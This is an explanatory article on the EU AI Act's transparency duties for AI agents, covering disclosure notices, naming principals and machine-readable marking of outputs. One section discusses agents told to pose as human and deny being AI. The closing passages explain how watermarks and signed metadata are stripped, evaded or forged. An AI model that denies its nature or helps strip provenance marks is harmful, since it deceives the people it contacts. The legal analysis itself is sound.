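# The EU AI Act's transparency duties, the NIST and ISO/IEC standards, and AI agents

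## What are the AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards, and what counts as an agent?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules for placing AI systems on the EU market and using them there. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and an amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved several of its deadlines. Its transparency rules are meant to let people tell when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at its output. They also require the makers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to document what they make.

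Three expert bodies write technical documents on the same subjects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide to finding and managing AI risks. ISO and IEC, two worldwide standards organisations, write international AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, that drafts the standards meant to support the Act.

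Following NIST's framework or the ISO/IEC standards does not automatically make a company compliant with the Act. NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023, well over a year before the EU adopted the Act, and SC 42 writes standards for a world market, so neither the framework nor most ISO/IEC standards were designed around the Act's requirements. They can help a company do work that the Act requires, but they give it no legal protection in the EU by themselves.

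The AI Act, the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards now have to cover AI agents. These are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, e-mail or code, with little human involvement between steps.

### A product-safety law with risk categories

The Act treats AI much as older EU laws treat lifts or medical devices. The maker checks the product against legal requirements before selling it, keeps the paperwork, and answers afterwards to a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe the Act as combining bans with pre-market checks of this kind, to which lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models later in the negotiations.

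A maker's duties depend on the system's risk. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview page for the public, describes four levels. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems come next and must meet the Act's detailed requirements. Systems that pose a transparency risk fall under Article 50, which covers notices and marking. The great majority of AI systems are in the lowest level and face no specific requirements.

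The levels can overlap. A recruitment agent that interviews applicants by chat is high-risk because of its use, and Article 50 also applies because it interacts with people.

A system becomes high-risk by one of two routes. It may be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws in Annex I of the Act, where those laws require a third-party assessment; a medical device is the usual example. Or its provider may intend it for a use in one of the eight areas of Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services such as credit. (Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.)

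Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it for. This test is hard to apply to agents, since an agent that can do almost any office task can also sort CVs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses throughout the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the rest of the material showed such uses to be feasible and foreseeable.

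The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many different products. The model is one component of an AI system, which is the whole product. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that when an agent runs on another company's model, the law regulates both the model and the agent, and often has two companies to hold responsible. Providers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", have further duties, and a model's autonomy and use of tools can be factors in that classification.

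### Who is responsible

The Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. An American company that sells an agent to European customers is a provider, even if it has no offices in the EU, and a European bank that uses the agent to answer its customers is a deployer.

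The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) (the Guidelines) cover harder cases of who counts as a provider or deployer. A public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use is a provider even though it sells nothing, and it can also be the deployer. A company that takes another firm's system, modifies it with new training data and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. Employees who work under a company's instructions are not separate deployers. A firm that only commissions an advertisement, and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, is not a deployer.

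Agents also involve a principal and third parties, roles that the Act does not define. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A third party is anyone the agent contacts or affects who did not instruct it. When a private person has an agent book a restaurant table, that person is the principal but not a deployer, because the use is personal, though the provider's duties still apply. The restaurant's staff are third parties.

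### Why an agent is an "AI system"

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It reads a complaint, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, issues the refund through the payment system and e-mails the customer. If the payment fails, it tries again or hands the case to an employee. Nannini and colleagues list five traits that set such a system apart from a model that only writes text, and the refund agent has them all:

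- it breaks a goal into sub-tasks and orders them;
- it calls external tools;
- it carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one;
- it changes things outside itself, here a bank balance and somebody's inbox;
- it adjusts its plan to the results.

The Act does not define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act, calls the boundary between agents and other AI "blurry and still evolving", and concludes that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents. The most important is the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1), which the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements.

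The refund agent easily meets four of the seven elements of the Act's definition of an AI system. It is machine-based, and it pursues objectives, which may be explicit or implicit. It also operates with some autonomy, which requires only that it produce an output that no human has controlled or exactly specified, so an agent that asks for confirmation before every payment still qualifies. Finally, under the definition a system "may" adapt after deployment, so it qualifies whether or not it learns in use.

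The fifth element, that the system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, is the main one that separates AI systems from other software. The Commission treats it as indispensable. A script that copies invoices from one program to another by fixed, human-written rules is not an AI system, however many tools it operates. An agent that runs on a language model meets this requirement because the model learned its behaviour from data.

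The rest of the definition in Article 3(1) covers outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" that can affect a physical or virtual environment. It does not mention actions, which has caused some doubt. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had asked the Commission to clarify its position and had warned that the definition might not capture what agents do autonomously.

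The wording answers that worry fairly well. The phrase "such as" leaves the list open. The Commission also reads "decisions" as covering a fully automated process that produces an outcome in the system's surroundings without human intervention, which fairly describes issuing a refund. It also counts digital spaces, data flows and software as "virtual environments".

Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent satisfies every element. Gardhouse and colleagues write more cautiously that "most" agents do, and the Commission says "typically", because people use the word "agent" for different things. The doubtful cases are probably unusual ones, such as a model that somebody calls an agent although it has no interface or other component around it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question in law, but it is close to settled in practice for ordinary commercial agents,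 because the Guidelines of July 2026 treat agents that interact with people as falling under Article 50.

The Act has mentioned agentic AI since July 2026, when the European Union legislature added Annex XIV. The annex lists codes for the kinds of technology that an independent body may apply to assess. One code covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agentic AI. The annex does not define the term or create separate duties for agents.

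### Which documents bind

This field has six kinds of document, and their legal force differs greatly. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, is proposed by the Commission, adopted by the Parliament and the Council, and directly binding in every Member State. Anyone who breaches Article 50 of the Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

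Commission guidelines explain how the Commission interprets a regulation. They are not legally binding, as both sets quoted above state, but Article 99 requires Member States to take them into account when applying penalties.

A code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, facilitates the drafting. The two relevant codes are the July 2025 code for general-purpose models and the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, or Marking Code, of 10 June 2026. Signing a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not a legal presumption that it complies. The legislature explains in recital 41 of the 2026 regulation that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Gardhouse and colleagues write that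 the general-purpose code does confer such a presumption, but the recital is the better authority.

That presumption comes from following a harmonised standard, which CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard is voluntary, so a company may prove compliance in another way. Drafts carry the prefix "prEN". According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the committee's first such standard came out that month and the rest were still in development.

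ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. European standards bodies are adopting some of them. Nannini and colleagues list one such draft, on logging, whose name, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, shows both its European and international status. Other standards are used only for reference. For example, the Commission compares the Act's notion of inference with the one in ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard, but gives that standard no legal effect.

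The AI RMF has even less connection to EU law. It is a voluntary framework from a US agency, and no provision of the Act attaches legal consequences to following it.

### The transparency duties and their dates

Three articles of the Act contain the main transparency duties. They run between different people, and they start at different times.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe | To whom | Applies from |
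|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, and a design that lets users interpret the output | Deployers | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 50(1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Notice that they are dealing with AI | The people concerned | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider of a generative system | Machine-readable marking of outputs | Anyone exposed to them | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
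| 50(3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Notice that the system is operating | The people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Deployer who produces deep fakes or certain public-interest texts | Disclosure that AI generated or altered them | The audience | 2 August 2026 |
| 53 | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Technical documentation; information for integrators; a summary of training content | Authorities on request; providers who build on the model; the public | 2 August 2025 |

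Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the high-risk dates and allowed the extra months for marking. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to its notes, the Parliament's position dates from 16 June and the Council's decision from 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May 2026 as the adoption date, which cannot be right if neither institution had yet taken its decision.

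The legislature postponed the high-risk rules, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were not ready in time. Article 50 still applied from that date, but providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their outputs. This extension covered only marking, so an agent that also talks to people still needed the Article 50(1) notice from August. In a press release, the European Commission (2026) added that its own enforcement powers and those of the national authorities would also start on 2 August. In December 2026, Article 50 applies in full to new and existing generative agents, and Article 53 to newly released models, while Article 13 will not apply for at least another year.

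Some high-risk agents will be exempt from Article 13 for longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If one unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. An agent may lose the exemption quickly if its provider replaces the underlying model or adds tools, but neither the article nor its recital makes clear which updates count as significant.

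## What must an agent tell the people it deals with?

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The binding text, which the European Commission's *Article 50* page gives as amended in July 2026, makes two exceptions. A provider need not arrange a notice where the system's artificial nature is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, or where the law authorises the system to detect or prosecute crime. (A police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public must still identify itself.)

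Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear, stand out from its surroundings and reach people no later than the first interaction. It must also meet any accessibility rules that apply to the product. In the Guidelines, the European Commission counts the first interaction separately for each person, so someone who joins a conversation late needs a notice too.

Neither paragraph mentions agents, and nearly everything specific to them is in the Guidelines, which are not binding. *EU AI Act* (2026), by the American law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that the Marking Code does not extend to Article 50(1). Providers therefore choose their own means of compliance, taking the Guidelines into account, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms.

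### Which contacts count

Article 50(1) applies only if a system meets all four conditions in paragraph 30 of the Guidelines. It must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and the interaction must be with natural persons (human beings).

The requirement of an AI system excludes out-of-office e-mails and rule-based quick replies, but not agents that run on language models.

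Interaction means an exchange in which each side can give input and respond to the other's. The agent may start the exchange, a single question and answer is enough, and actions count as well as words. A camera that only checks faces at a door does not interact with people, and neither does a spam filter that collects a user's corrections.

Whether an agent deals directly with people matters most where it works alongside staff. If an employee uses AI to draft a reply, reviews it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and Article 50(1) does not apply. It is not enough that an employee could step in. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, the AI replies need disclosure unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them as the customer's main contact. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, by two lawyers at the firm Stibbe, compares this with the EU's data protection rule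 on automated decisions, under which a token human check does not count either. It adds that the comparison is imperfect, because the data protection rule depends on who made a decision and Article 50(1) on who the customer is dealing with.

The duty applies only to dealings with natural persons, so it does not cover backend calls between AI systems, including agents, if nobody intends the outputs to reach a human. It does cover business contacts, because an employee who responds on a company's behalf is still a natural person.

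Article 50(1) does not cover people whom an agent affects without dealing with them. Nannini and colleagues argue that transparency extends to everyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions affect, but this is hard to reconcile with the word "directly" in the Article. A job applicant whose CV an agent ranks low has not interacted with it. Any right the applicant has to be told comes from the separate rules for high-risk systems, which require deployers to inform people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them.

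### What the Guidelines add for agents

Article 50(1) covers systems "intended" to interact with people, but paragraph 31 of the Guidelines covers agents "capable" of doing so while making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating contracts or buying things. Lawyers writing for Lexgo observe that this goes beyond the Act's wording. The difference hardly matters for an agent sold with a telephone tool, since its provider plainly intends it to talk to people. It matters more if an agent has only a browser and ends up in a live chat with a shop employee. The provider could then argue that it never intended such contact, and the Act's wording gives that argument some support.

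Under paragraph 31, an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. The Commission reasons that people should know where a communication comes from, who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for what it does. The duty also covers agents that reach people through other agents.

Providers often cannot tell in advance whom an agent will meet. A general-purpose agent may fill in forms one day and argue with a landlord the next. In such cases, the provider should design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. *Part 1*, an analysis of an earlier draft by the Irish law firm William Fry, describes this as a shift from disclosure where contact is certain to disclosure where contact is plausible. Faegre Drinker writes that the agent must disclose itself wherever contact is "possible", but the final text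 sets the threshold at "reasonably likely". An agent that sends data to a server would therefore not have to identify itself just because an engineer might one day read the message.

The agent should also disclose that it is an AI system to the person who instructs it, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including when it relies on material from other AI systems. Someone about to approve a payment would then know that an AI system is asking. The Guidelines do not require the agent to reaffirm at these steps on whose behalf it is acting, although the summary in Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* includes this. Such a requirement would make little sense, because the reminders go to the person giving the instructions, who normally knows whom the agent represents.

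### The form and timing of the notice

A provider may choose any technique that is clear and timely and takes account of children, older people and people with disabilities where the agent is likely to interact with them. The European Commission's examples include a label at the top of an e-mail, a banner near the input field of a chat, and a spoken sentence at the start of a call. A distinctive tone can help people with impaired vision but is not enough by itself.

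The Guidelines also list techniques that do not suffice on their own:

- a notice that appears only in terms and conditions, in documentation or behind a link;
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot perceive, although this may help with the separate duty to mark outputs;
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like persona that could mislead;
- a general statement that a website's services use AI;
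- a purely technical description, such as a statement that the system uses LLMs (large language models).

Many products call their agents assistants, but a stranger can't tell from that word that an agent is an AI, because human secretaries are called assistants too. It is less certain whether a notice must contain the words "artificial intelligence". *Update on AI transparency in advertising*, a commentary by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, suggests that a plainly mechanical name, such as "Robot Buddy" for a customer service agent, could often be enough, but concedes that this view may not prevail. A provider can avoid the doubt by adding a short sentence that says the agent is an artificial intelligence.

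One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The European Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including long conversations with people in distress, AI companions, and financial, legal or health advice. It also lists situations in which people need to stay aware of an agent's actions and in control of them, a category broad enough to cover much of what agents do for their own users. But it warns that notices should be proportionate, because people stop noticing banners they see too often. *Always read the label*, the law firm Reed Smith's review of the final rules, compares this problem to the one that data protection notices created.

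Providers must also ensure disclosure at any point in the conversation when someone asks what the system is, or when the exchange suggests that the person is likely to be confused about it. The European Commission's May consultation draft, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dell'AI Act* (2026; the Italian title is from the site that hosts it), only "encouraged" providers to do this.

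### Proving who the agent is

A spoken or written notice doesn't prove whom an agent represents, since a fraudster's agent can also claim to be calling for a bank. The Guidelines therefore suggest that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. A footnote names the EU Digital Identity Wallet as a possible tool. This is an application in which people and organisations can keep officially recognised electronic credentials. The European Commission writes that these wallets, and the European Business Wallets it has proposed for companies, could hold attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations.

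A provider could use this when a company's agent negotiates with a supplier. The company would first obtain an attestation that the agent may negotiate for it up to a certain sum. The agent would present the attestation when it contacted the supplier, whose software would check who had issued it and whether it was still valid. The supplier would then know whom the agent represents and what it may agree to, which is much more than it would learn from a notice that the agent is AI.

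The suggestion creates no duty, and it works only if the recipient has software to check the credential, which a waiter answering the telephone does not have. Even if the check succeeds, the person needs a notice in words or another form they can perceive, because a machine-readable signal alone does not satisfy Article 50(1).

Verification is still needed. Nannini and colleagues cite research on identity spoofing, in which an attacker makes one agent pass for another. They conclude that spoofing makes the duty to inform impossible to fulfil, because the person cannot tell which system is present. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* makes a related argument that labels on outputs should let others check who created an output and whether anyone has altered it. NIST is also working on agent identity.

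### The narrow exception for obvious AI

A provider that relies on obviousness must assess it and be able to demonstrate it. The test resembles the "average consumer" test in EU consumer law and has two steps. The provider first identifies the audience, including people outside the target group who are reasonably likely to encounter the system. It then considers how well informed and attentive an average member of that audience would be in the circumstances.

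The European Commission applies the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left" about what the person is dealing with. Knowing that chatbots and agents exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. A provider cannot rely on the exception if the system is open to the public and its audience includes children or others to whom it is less obvious that the system is AI. A help-desk chatbot on an online platform therefore needs a notice, while an internal tool for trained, AI-literate staff does not.

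The treatment of programming tools looks inconsistent at first. The Guidelines list coding agents among the systems that Article 50(1) covers, yet they exempt code assistants and code-review chatbots available only to professional developers. The two statements answer different questions. A coding agent can hold an exchange with people, so it is within the scope of the article, and the provider must then ask whether its nature is obvious to the people it meets. For a tool that only professional developers can use, it normally is. The same agent sold to the general public would need a notice. So, probably, would one that replies to strangers' questions on a public software project, because those strangers may well expect a human programmer. (Simple code auto-completion is outside Article 50(1) altogether, since it does not amount to interaction.)

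This exception will rarely apply to an agent that contacts third parties. These people did not choose the product or open its interface, and a good synthetic voice gives them little reason to suspect that they are talking to an AI. Even where the exception applies, consumer law may require a trader to tell customers, before they sign a contract, that AI is a main characteristic of the service.

### Does the law require an agent to name its principal?

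Article 50(1) requires providers to tell people only that they are interacting with an AI system. It does not mention the person behind the system. Article 50(5) governs how providers convey the information required by the other paragraphs and does not add to it. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, does not mention the person behind the system either. As quoted in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), the recital describes transparency as including traceability, explainability and making people aware that they are dealing with AI. "Traceability" could support a duty to reveal who is behind an agent, but a recital can only help to interpret an article, not add a duty to it.

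The drafting history supports this conclusion. The European Commission's May 2026 draft interpretation of the same article required only that an agent disclose "itself". The principal first appeared in the July text, in what Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI generated content* calls a substantially expanded section on agents. The legislature amended the Act that month but left Article 50(1) unchanged. According to Conventus Law, the Commission had considered using that amendment to add agent concepts to the Act but decided against it.

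There is a reasonable argument that Article 50 also requires an agent to name its principal. The article is meant to reduce impersonation and deception, and the EU's courts often interpret provisions in light of their purpose. A person who hears "I am an AI system" may still be badly misled about whether a bank, a competitor or a swindler sent it. Giving a false name for the principal would also come close to the deception the article is meant to prevent, but requiring every agent to volunteer the name would go much further than forbidding that lie.

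Commentators differ mainly in how they present the point:

| Commentator | Treatment of the duty to name the principal |
|---|---|
| Travers Smith's *Is it a bot?* | Describes it as part of what Article 50(1) requires |
| Faegre Drinker | Calls it a "dual disclosure requirement", in Guidelines that it describes as non-binding |
| William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* | Attributes it to the Guidelines' "decisively agentic reading" of the article |
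| Reed Smith | Notes that Article 50 does not make the extent of these expectations obvious, and that much of the detail is only in the Guidelines |

Reed Smith's account is the most accurate. The duty to reveal that an agent is AI is law, but the general duty to name its principal rests, for now, on guidance, even though the Commission wrote "must" in paragraph 31. A provider that ignores the duty to name the principal takes a risk, because authorities are likely to start from the Guidelines. Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, has already published advice that repeats the four conditions and covers agents (*Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*). But to fine a provider solely for leaving out the principal, an authority would have to persuade a court that Article 50(1) itself requires the name.

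Other laws sometimes require an agent to say whom it represents. Under Article 8(5) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a trader who telephones a consumer to sell something must state at the start of the call who is calling and, where relevant, on whose behalf. No such rule applies when a private customer's agent calls a restaurant. Paragraph 31 also leaves open how precisely an agent must identify a private principal, such as whether "a customer who wishes to book" would be enough.

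### When someone tells the agent to pose as human

A company might instruct its sales agent to introduce itself as "Thomas from customer service" and to deny being AI. Article 50(1) places responsibility first on the provider. According to the European Commission, the provider must ensure that people are told they are dealing with AI for as long as the system is in service, whoever deploys or uses it. Together with the duty to disclose when asked, this means that a compliant agent should identify itself as AI despite the instruction. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), another law firm's analysis, agrees that if someone asks the machine whether it is a machine, "it must answer honestly".

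It is unclear how well the design must resist attempts to suppress the notice. Article 50(2) requires technical solutions for marking outputs to be "robust", but Article 50(1) does not use that word. If a deployer defeats a well-designed notice through an elaborate series of prompts, the provider can fairly argue that it designed the system as the law requires. The provider would have a much weaker case if it sold the agent with a switch for turning the notice off, or if one line of instructions could suppress it. Researchers have tested whether models disclose that they are AI when given such instructions.

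The deployer's own position is more comfortable than one might expect. The lawyers writing for Lexgo stress that Article 50(1) binds only providers, although deployers may need to cooperate so that the built-in notice works. A company that merely gives the deceptive instruction does not itself breach the article. It may still be liable in other ways:

- It may have become a provider. Reed Smith advise companies to check whether modifying, rebranding or white-labelling another firm's system (selling it under their own label) has this effect. A company that builds an agent for its own use is a provider from the start.
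- It may have broken consumer law. Travers Smith write that failure to disclose an AI interaction may be a misleading practice under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Gleiss Lutz add that competitors and consumer organisations can seek court orders against companies that breach the transparency rules.
- It may owe a separate notice under Article 50(4) if the agent's voice amounts to a deep fake, for example because it imitates a real employee. Reed Smith point out that the Guidelines do not fully explain whether one notice can satisfy both duties.

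Private users face the fewest constraints. Someone who tells an agent to pose as him when it writes to landlords is not a deployer under the AI Act, because his use is personal. The directive on commercial practices does not cover him either, because it applies to traders. Fraud and other general laws still apply to him, but the landlord's protection under the AI Act depends entirely on how the provider built the agent.

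### One agent, three contacts

Suppose Lena Novak, a private person, asks a consumer AI agent to book a restaurant table by telephone, e-mail a landlord about a flat and get a price from a removal company whose own AI agent answers enquiries. The product is open to the general public, so its provider cannot assume that it is obvious to every user that they are dealing with AI. The agent should tell Lena that it is AI when the session starts.

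The telephone call is a direct, real-time exchange with a person, even though the employee answers for a business. Before discussing the booking, the agent might say, "This is an AI system calling on behalf of Lena Novak." The law requires the first half of that sentence, and the Guidelines add the second. If the employee hands the telephone to the manager, the manager needs the notice too, because this is the manager's first interaction with the agent. If the manager asks whether Lena is on the line, the agent must make clear that it is AI. The rules on marking outputs also apply because the agent speaks with a synthetic voice.

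**The e-mail to the landlord.** The Commission's examples include an e-mail from an agent with an AI label at the top, so the message should open with a line stating that an AI system wrote and sent it for Lena. A tag in the technical header is not enough because the landlord would never see it, and small print under the signature is easy to miss. Later messages in the same exchange usually need no further notice. But if the landlord writes back "It was nice to hear from you, Lena, are you free on Friday?", he has probably mistaken the agent for her, and the agent should correct him. If the agent only drafts the e-mail, and Lena properly reviews it and sends it from her own account, the landlord is dealing with Lena and Article 50(1) does not apply.

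When Lena's agent queries the removal company's agent, no notice is due if the two systems exchange only data about dates, volumes and prices and nobody intends a person to read it. Lena's agent can rarely rule out a human reader, because the company's agent may pass unusual requests to a dispatcher, who reads and answers them. According to a Lexgo article, a machine-to-machine exchange is still covered where it is one link in a chain that ends with a person. If such a handover is reasonably likely, Lena's agent should identify itself and Lena in its first message, in words a dispatcher would understand. The removal company's agent needs the same design if it may deal with people. Faegre Drinker write that each such agent in a chain must meet the requirements independently.

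When the agent reports to Lena, it should remind her that it is an AI system before she approves a deposit. The Guidelines also call for this reminder when the agent has relied on another AI system, as it has for the removal price. They do not expressly require the agent to tell her that the price came from an AI system, but she could judge the offer better if it did.

### Fines and enforcement

A provider that breaches Article 50(1) risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for EU institutions and agencies is €750,000. Authorities must keep fines proportionate, and the European Commission lists factors such as the gravity and duration of the breach, whether it was intentional and how far the company cooperated. Selling an agent with a "pose as human" setting would count as evidence that the breach was intentional.

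National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on, as is the case for many of the best-known agents. It also supervises AI systems built into the very large platforms and search engines designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, including the restaurant employee or the landlord in the example.

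Some of these national arrangements were late. After Article 50 began to apply, Gleiss Lutz reported that Germany's implementing law was still going through the legislative process. In Reed Smith's experience in August 2026, scrutiny of synthetic content came mainly from consumer and data protection authorities, which enforce separate laws.

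## Which of an agent's outputs must be marked as AI-generated?

A notice at the start of a call or an e-mail informs one person about one exchange, but much of what an agent produces, such as a report or a picture, can reach many other people. Article 50(2) of the AI Act covers such content by requiring providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems as well as new ones.

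Marking and detection are separate obligations, and the European Commission states in the Guidelines that fulfilling only one is not enough. A provider that puts a hidden signal in its images but offers no way to find it therefore breaches the article. The detection tool must give a result that people can read, and it must be available to people who may come across the content. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people by their first exposure. The Commission interprets first exposure here as the moment when someone decides to check a piece of content and opens the tool, so someone who never checks may never learn that AI made the content.

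An agent's provider may rely on marks that another company's model adds, but it remains responsible if they are missing or inadequate.

### The four qualities of a marking solution

Under Article 50(2), technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible. The European Commission defines the four terms as follows:

- **Effectiveness** is the ability to detect the provider's marks and enable people to distinguish its AI content from other content.
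- **Reliability** is the ability to identify AI content accurately in normal conditions, across the variety of content that the system produces.
- **Robustness** is the ability to do so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- **Interoperability** is the ability of different marking and detection solutions to work together across systems and actors, whatever technique each provider uses.

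A provider's techniques must meet these requirements in combination, so one technique may make up for another's weakness. Technical feasibility is an objective test that does not depend on the individual provider's resources, although the Act separately takes the cost of implementation into account. Providers need not adopt experimental techniques, but they must update the ones they use as accepted practice improves.

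### Which outputs count

Paragraph 58 of the Guidelines confirms that Article 50(2) covers agentic systems that generate audio, images, video or text. Under paragraph 63, an agent's actions are covered only if their output is AI-generated or manipulated content that people can perceive in one of those four forms. The European Commission bases this test on the rule's purpose of protecting people from deception, so it excludes content that nobody is meant to interpret, verify or act on.

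The following are outside the duty:

- intermediate steps such as reasoning;
- web requests and browser actions;
- source code, including comments that form part of it, and configuration files;
- messages between agents that software processes automatically and no person sees;
- single words, image captions and interface labels;
- existing content that the agent only selects, ranks or arranges.

An agent's action can be exempt from marking even when the content it delivers is not. When an agent posts a product review, the web request it sends needs no mark, but the review inside the request is text for people to read. A comment inside a program is also exempt, but a separate user manual by the same agent probably is not, because its readers are human. The Guidelines exempt an agent's reasoning as an intermediate step, but some products show users a summary of that reasoning, which looks more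 like an ordinary text output.

The exemption for messages between agents no longer fits if one reaches a person, such as the removal company's dispatcher in the earlier example.

Article 50(2) also exempts assistance with standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the user's input. An agent that corrects the grammar of a letter, or translates it, need not mark the result. One that summarises the letter, or rewrites it so that its style and meaning change, must do so. (A third exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.)

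Paragraph 87 of the Guidelines allows some business systems to leave their outputs unmarked if they meet three conditions. The output must be strictly technical, such as an engineering design or a maintenance instruction. It must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. It must also not be intended for outsiders, and safeguards such as access controls must prevent foreseeable misuse. Reed Smith (2026) also lists three conditions but omits the requirement that the output be strictly technical, which most office agents would fail. For example, an agent that writes staff appraisals does not qualify, even if the company restricts access to them.

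Telephone agents may benefit from a different concession. Paragraph 88 allows content to go unmarked if people consume it immediately, nobody records, stores or passes it on, marking is not technically feasible, and the people exposed to it know that it is AI-generated. A synthetic voice on an unrecorded call could qualify if the agent has said that it is an AI. A company that records its calls cannot rely on this concession.

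### How the marks work and how they fail

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. To mark an image with metadata, the system first adds a statement to the file that AI generated the image. It then computes a short digest of the image and the statement, and signs the digest with a private key that only the provider holds. Checking software recomputes the digest and verifies the signature with the provider's public certificate. If someone has changed the image or the statement, the check fails.

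Signed metadata is precise but easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and a website may discard the metadata when someone uploads the file. Anyone checking the picture then cannot tell whether it is an AI image whose metadata was removed or a photograph that never had any. Plain text has no place to store metadata.

Content credentials are the best-known form of signed metadata. An industry coalition, C2PA, publishes the specification, and ISO is working on an international standard for them, numbered 22144. Such a standard would give providers a common file-level format, so one checker could read the marks of many companies. It would not help with plain text, and it has no special status under Article 50.

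A watermark hides the signal in the content itself. For an image, the system changes many pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. It may do this while the model is generating the image or afterwards. A detector that has the key looks for the pattern. The watermark can survive a screenshot, because a screenshot copies the pixels too. Cropping, rotating or stretching the image can still prevent detection by moving the pattern. An attacker can also use another AI model to redraw the picture in order to remove the watermark, or copy the watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look fake.

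A common way to watermark text is to influence the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several tokens would fit equally well. The system uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select some of these candidates, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose them. Each choice looks natural, but a detector with the same key can count how many of the selected tokens appear in the text. If a long text contains so many that chance is a very unlikely explanation, this indicates the watermark.

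This statistical method needs enough words and enough freedom to choose them. A short message contains too few choices for a confident result, and a list of names or a legal quotation leaves the model little freedom, however long it is. Paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back, replaces the chosen words. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can have a second model do either in seconds.

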